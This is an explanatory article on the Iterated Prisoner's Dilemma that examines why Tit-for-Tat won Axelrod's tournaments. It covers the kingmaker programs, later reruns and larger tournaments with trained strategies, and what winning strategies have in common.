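With a benefit three times the cost and a 5% error rate, the population evolved from each of 10,000 random starting mixes of strategies. In 77% of cases it settled into a cooperative mixture in which Forgiver made up 82.6% of the players and TFT 4.1%. GRIM took over in 18% of cases and ALLD in 5%. When the benefit was only twice the cost, GRIM took over in 52% of cases and the Forgiver mixture in 33%.

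## Why did Tit-for-Tat win Axelrod's tournaments?

TFT won because more than half of the programs in both tournaments were nice, and because some of the others went back to cooperating after TFT punished them. Only five of the 26 distinct memory-one strategies are nice. TFT averaged 2.52 points per round in the first tournament and 2.88 in recent reruns of the second, compared with 2.43 among the 26.

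### Two programs decided the first tournament

Axelrod counted eight of the 15 programs in the first tournament as nice, including some that defected only in the last two rounds. These eight took the top eight places. Each scored about 600 points against every nice program, so their order depended on the seven programs that were not nice.

The table uses the match scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint. Apart from TFT and GRIM, the programs carry their authors' names.

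| Program | Average against the eight nice programs | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average against the other five | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 599 | 597 | 597 | 317 | 504 |
| Tideman–Chieruzzi | 599 | 310 | 601 | 361 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 599 | 433 | 158 | 381 | 486 |
| Stein–Rapoport | 599 | 319 | 200 | 371 | 478 |
| GRIM | 599 | 307 | 207 | 360 | 473 |

TFT won because of two other programs, Graaskamp and Downing. Axelrod called such programs kingmakers because they do badly themselves but largely determine the ranking of the top programs.

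Downing estimates how often its opponent cooperates after a C and how often after a D, then chooses the moves that would earn it the most. Both estimates start at one half. If an opponent cooperated equally often whatever Downing played, the best reply would be to defect, so Downing defects in the first two rounds. TFT punishes both defections but cooperates again as soon as Downing does, so Downing learns that cooperating earns more. GRIM never cooperates again after the first defection, so Downing gains nothing by cooperating.

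Without these two opponents, TFT would have averaged 490 points and come eighth of 13, behind all seven other nice programs. Nydegger would have won with 515.

Over the whole tournament, TFT scored 680 more points than GRIM against Graaskamp and Downing, while GRIM scored 287 more than TFT against RANDOM and an anonymous entry. No program that defected first in Axelrod's tournament was as easy to exploit as D-CCCC. GRIM scored at most 598 against any of them, compared with 995 against D-CCCC in a match of the same length.

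Nobody can rerun the first tournament exactly, because the original code no longer exists. The Axelrod-Python library contains versions of the programs rebuilt from the published descriptions. *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, in the library's documentation, prints a run in which TFT came fourth and notes that TFT typically doesn't win this version, possibly because the rebuilt programs differ from the originals. In another rerun, on Vincent Knight's blog Un peu de math, TFT came eighth, although the top eight programs scored almost the same. TFT's original lead over Tideman–Chieruzzi was also small, and it came from how Graaskamp and Downing responded to TFT, so a small difference in the rebuilt version of either program could plausibly change the winner.

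### Entrants who expected to meet Tit-for-Tat

Most entrants to the first tournament already knew that TFT was strong, because they had a description of a preliminary tournament in which it came second and of a variant that it won. Axelrod writes that many of them took TFT's principle and tried to improve on it. JOSS was one such attempt and finished 12th.

In the second tournament, 39 of the 62 entries were nice. All but one of the top 15 programs were nice, and all but one of the bottom 15 were not. Some entrants had concluded from Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament that it pays to be nice and forgiving, and others that it pays to exploit people who are.

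Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. One program that exploited it was TESTER, which defects in the first round. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER apologises by cooperating and plays TFT from then on. Otherwise it soon starts defecting every other round. TESTER never defects twice in a row against tit-for-two-tats, so tit-for-two-tats always cooperates and averages 1.5 points per round in the long run, while TESTER averages 4. TFT defects immediately after TESTER's first defection, which makes TESTER apologise and switch to playing TFT.

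TESTER and TRANQUILIZER exploited lenient programs but lost too many points against programs that retaliated. TESTER finished 46th, and TRANQUILIZER, which begins to defect only after a dozen or more rounds of cooperation, finished 27th. TFT did well in this mixture of exploiters and retaliators because it punishes quickly and never exploits other programs.

Axelrod acknowledged that part of TFT's success might come from entrants who expected to meet it and designed their programs to do well with it. The only way to do well with TFT is to cooperate, which also raises TFT's score.

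Axelrod tested how much the mix of entries mattered by constructing six hypothetical tournaments, each giving more weight to a different type of program. TFT won five and came second in the sixth. Its win therefore did not depend on the exact proportions of the entries, but all six tournaments drew on the same 63 programs (the 62 entries and RANDOM).

Those 63 programs were also less varied than you would expect from so many. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five opponents, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, accounted for 97.9% of the variation in overall average scores. Knight and colleagues got 95.7% when they repeated the analysis on their reruns.

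### Changing the format, the measure and the payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues asked whether TFT would have won the first tournament under different rules. They kept the published match scores but split the 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways. The highest scorer in each group advanced to a three-program final, also a round robin decided on points.

| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
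|---|---|---|
| Tideman–Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein–Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| TFT | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| GRIM | 21.1% | 4.9% |

TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals. About 85% of the finalists were nice, so the last two rounds often decided the result. Tideman–Chieruzzi and Stein–Rapoport both defect in those rounds. Against TFT, such a program earns 5 points in round 199 and 1 in round 200, and finishes with 600 points to TFT's 595. Against its own copy it scores 596, because both defect in both rounds. In a final between Stein–Rapoport, TFT and Nydegger, Stein–Rapoport wins with 1,796 points to 1,795 for each of the others.

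This re-analysis shows that the format can change the winner, but it gives little guidance on how to play well in general, because the winners relied on knowing which round was last. Axelrod concealed the match length in the second tournament, and TFT won again.

When the programs are ranked by how many opponents they outscored, TFT comes last and, by the printed scores, JOSS comes first, having outscored 12 of its 14 opponents. Rapoport and colleagues found that this ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by points, with a rank correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that outscored more opponents tended to score fewer points in total.

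Axelrod had told entrants to maximise their points, so ranking the programs by wins judges them on a goal nobody had set. Rapoport and colleagues defend counting wins by pointing out that a football league doesn't rank teams by goals scored, and they suspect that most entrants were trying to win individual matches anyway.

Their argument about payoffs is a conjecture. They doubt that TFT would win with T=200, R=1, P=−1 and S=−200, because a single defection against it after a long run of cooperation would wipe out everything it had earned. The arithmetic supports them for a single match. If a program cooperated with TFT for 198 rounds and then defected twice, TFT would finish with −3 points and the other program with 397. Testing the conjecture on the whole field would require the lost code, because at least one program, Downing, chooses its moves by their expected payoff and might play differently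 under these payoffs.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The Fortran programs from the second tournament survive. Knight and colleagues got them running again, changing only what a modern compiler requires and fixing one bug, and published their reruns in 2025. Some of the programs choose at random, so the result varies from run to run, and Axelrod's published ranking comes from a single tournament.

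Across 25,000 reruns, TFT had the highest average score, 2.878 points per round, and won 63.2% of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original tournament, averaged 2.861 and won 31.4%. Seven other programs won the rest. TFT was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random numbers another program would have won more than a third of the time.

Borufsen's program plays much like TFT, but it can break out of mutual defection and feuds in which the players take turns defecting. Every 25 rounds, it checks whether the opponent seems random or very hostile, and defects if so.

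Most programs finished close to their original places. Among the top programs, Danny Champion's moved the most, falling from second to 12th. Its code did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected this, but they can't tell whether the bug affected the published result.

In the reruns, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. TFT cooperated in 92% of its rounds, compared with 60% against the 26 memory-one strategies.

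Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took the 209 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library that were not in the tournament and added each one alone, then every possible pair, triple and group of four. This made almost 79 million tournaments.

| Newcomers | Tournaments | TFT wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
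| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

TFT's share with one newcomer is higher than in the plain reruns, probably because these figures are based on 250 repetitions of every match, which removes most of the luck. Knight and colleagues don't explain why the share falls until there are three newcomers and then rises again.

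The newcomers almost never won here, although they include the strategies that lead the largest tournaments. Even when four of them were added, 63 of the 67 programs came from Axelrod's field. The preprint calls TFT remarkably robust when most opponents come from the original pool. In *A new preprint*, a blog post about the work, Knight is more critical, concluding that Axelrod's second tournament was unusually well suited to TFT. He writes, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

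### Larger fields

TFT lost its lead when Knight and colleagues changed the field or the rules further. After they added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament to Axelrod's second field, ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834, and TFT came fourth with 2.812, behind Borufsen's program and Generous TFT. When each move in the original field had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, TFT finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Knight and colleagues note that this test is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have made their programs more forgiving if they had expected mistakes.

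The largest tournament combined Axelrod's 63 programs with the 209 from the library. The winner averaged 2.802. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th with 2.735, so TFT finished lower. Eleven of the top 15 were computer-trained strategies.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to play the game. For most of them, they kept a population of 40 candidates and scored each one against a large collection of opponents. In each of 500 generations, the best ten survived, and altered and recombined versions of them filled the other places. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. The 11 highest scorers were all trained strategies, and TFT never won the tournament.

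| Trained strategy | What it remembers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | Opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | 2.955 |
| Best with one opening move and one recent round | Opponent's first move and both players' last moves | 2.912 |
| Best memory-one | Both players' last moves | 2.901 |

Longer memory therefore helped, but the best strategy scored only about 11 points more than the best memory-one strategy over a 200-round match. Remembering the opponent's first move accounts for about a fifth of that difference.

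After CC, CD, DC and DD, the trained memory-one strategy cooperates with probabilities of 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. It forgives about half of defections, but like GRIM it never cooperates after DC, so it keeps exploiting any opponent that keeps cooperating. It also meets Akin's conditions for a good strategy.

When Harper and colleagues trained a memory-one strategy that could not choose at random, the result was GRIM, although the training could just as easily have produced TFT. GRIM's advantage over TFT therefore also appears against a collection that includes many well-known strategies from the research literature, and does not depend on giving every memory-one strategy equal weight.

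The trained strategies had an advantage in that tournament because they had practised against many of the same opponents. The best of them cooperated with one another from the start and gained their lead by retaliating quickly and exploiting weak opponents that defected, not by defecting first. ALLD outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, more than almost any other strategy, but did not finish in the top 15 on points.

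### What the winners have in common

To avoid relying on one fixed field, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), randomly selected 3 to 195 strategies from the library 11,400 times. Each selection played four tournaments, for a total of 45,600: a standard one, one with mistakes, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both.

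No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. TFT was not among the 15 best in any of the four kinds. Ten of the 15 best in the standard tournaments were trained strategies from the 2017 work.

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a successful strategy should:

- be nice, unless there are mistakes or the matches are short
- punish readily in short matches, and be generous when there are mistakes
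- be a little envious, meaning that it sometimes tries to outscore its opponent
- be clever
- adapt to the other strategies in the field

The first two points refine Axelrod's advice. The next two contradict it, since he warned players against envy and against being too clever.

The advice on envy concerns the reply after DC, the only reply on which TFT and GRIM differ. In tournaments without mistakes, the winners exploited their opponents either slightly or heavily.

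In most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average strategy in its field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may explain TFT's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents cooperates about as often as they do. The second tournament doesn't fit this explanation well, because TFT cooperated in 92% of rounds while the field averaged 75%. TFT matches the cooperation of its own opponents, but they cooperate more with TFT than with most other programs.

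### What each side may conclude

In TFT's defense, it did very well among strategies that people had designed to score well. Entrants to the second tournament knew that TFT was the program to beat, but none of them outscored it. TFT also won most of the reruns and most of the tournaments with a few extra entries. For someone who expects to meet opponents of this kind, those results are more relevant than an average over all 26 memory-one strategies.

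The defence needs one restriction, because the trained strategies were also made to score well and TFT never won among them. Its success depends on meeting many opponents that cooperate with a strategy that reciprocates, and few that another strategy could exploit for much more than 3 points per round.

The critics are right that a win in one field of programs does not carry over to others. The first tournament is their strongest evidence, since removing two of the 15 programs would have dropped TFT to eighth place. The second is weaker evidence, because TFT kept its lead there under many small changes to the field.

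The critics' evidence also comes from particular sets of strategies. The Axelrod-Python library contains strategies that researchers and volunteers chose to write, and the 2017 tournament included five versions of RANDOM and five of Generous TFT. In *A new preprint*, Knight accepts that even the largest tournament can only approximate the enormous range of possible strategies.
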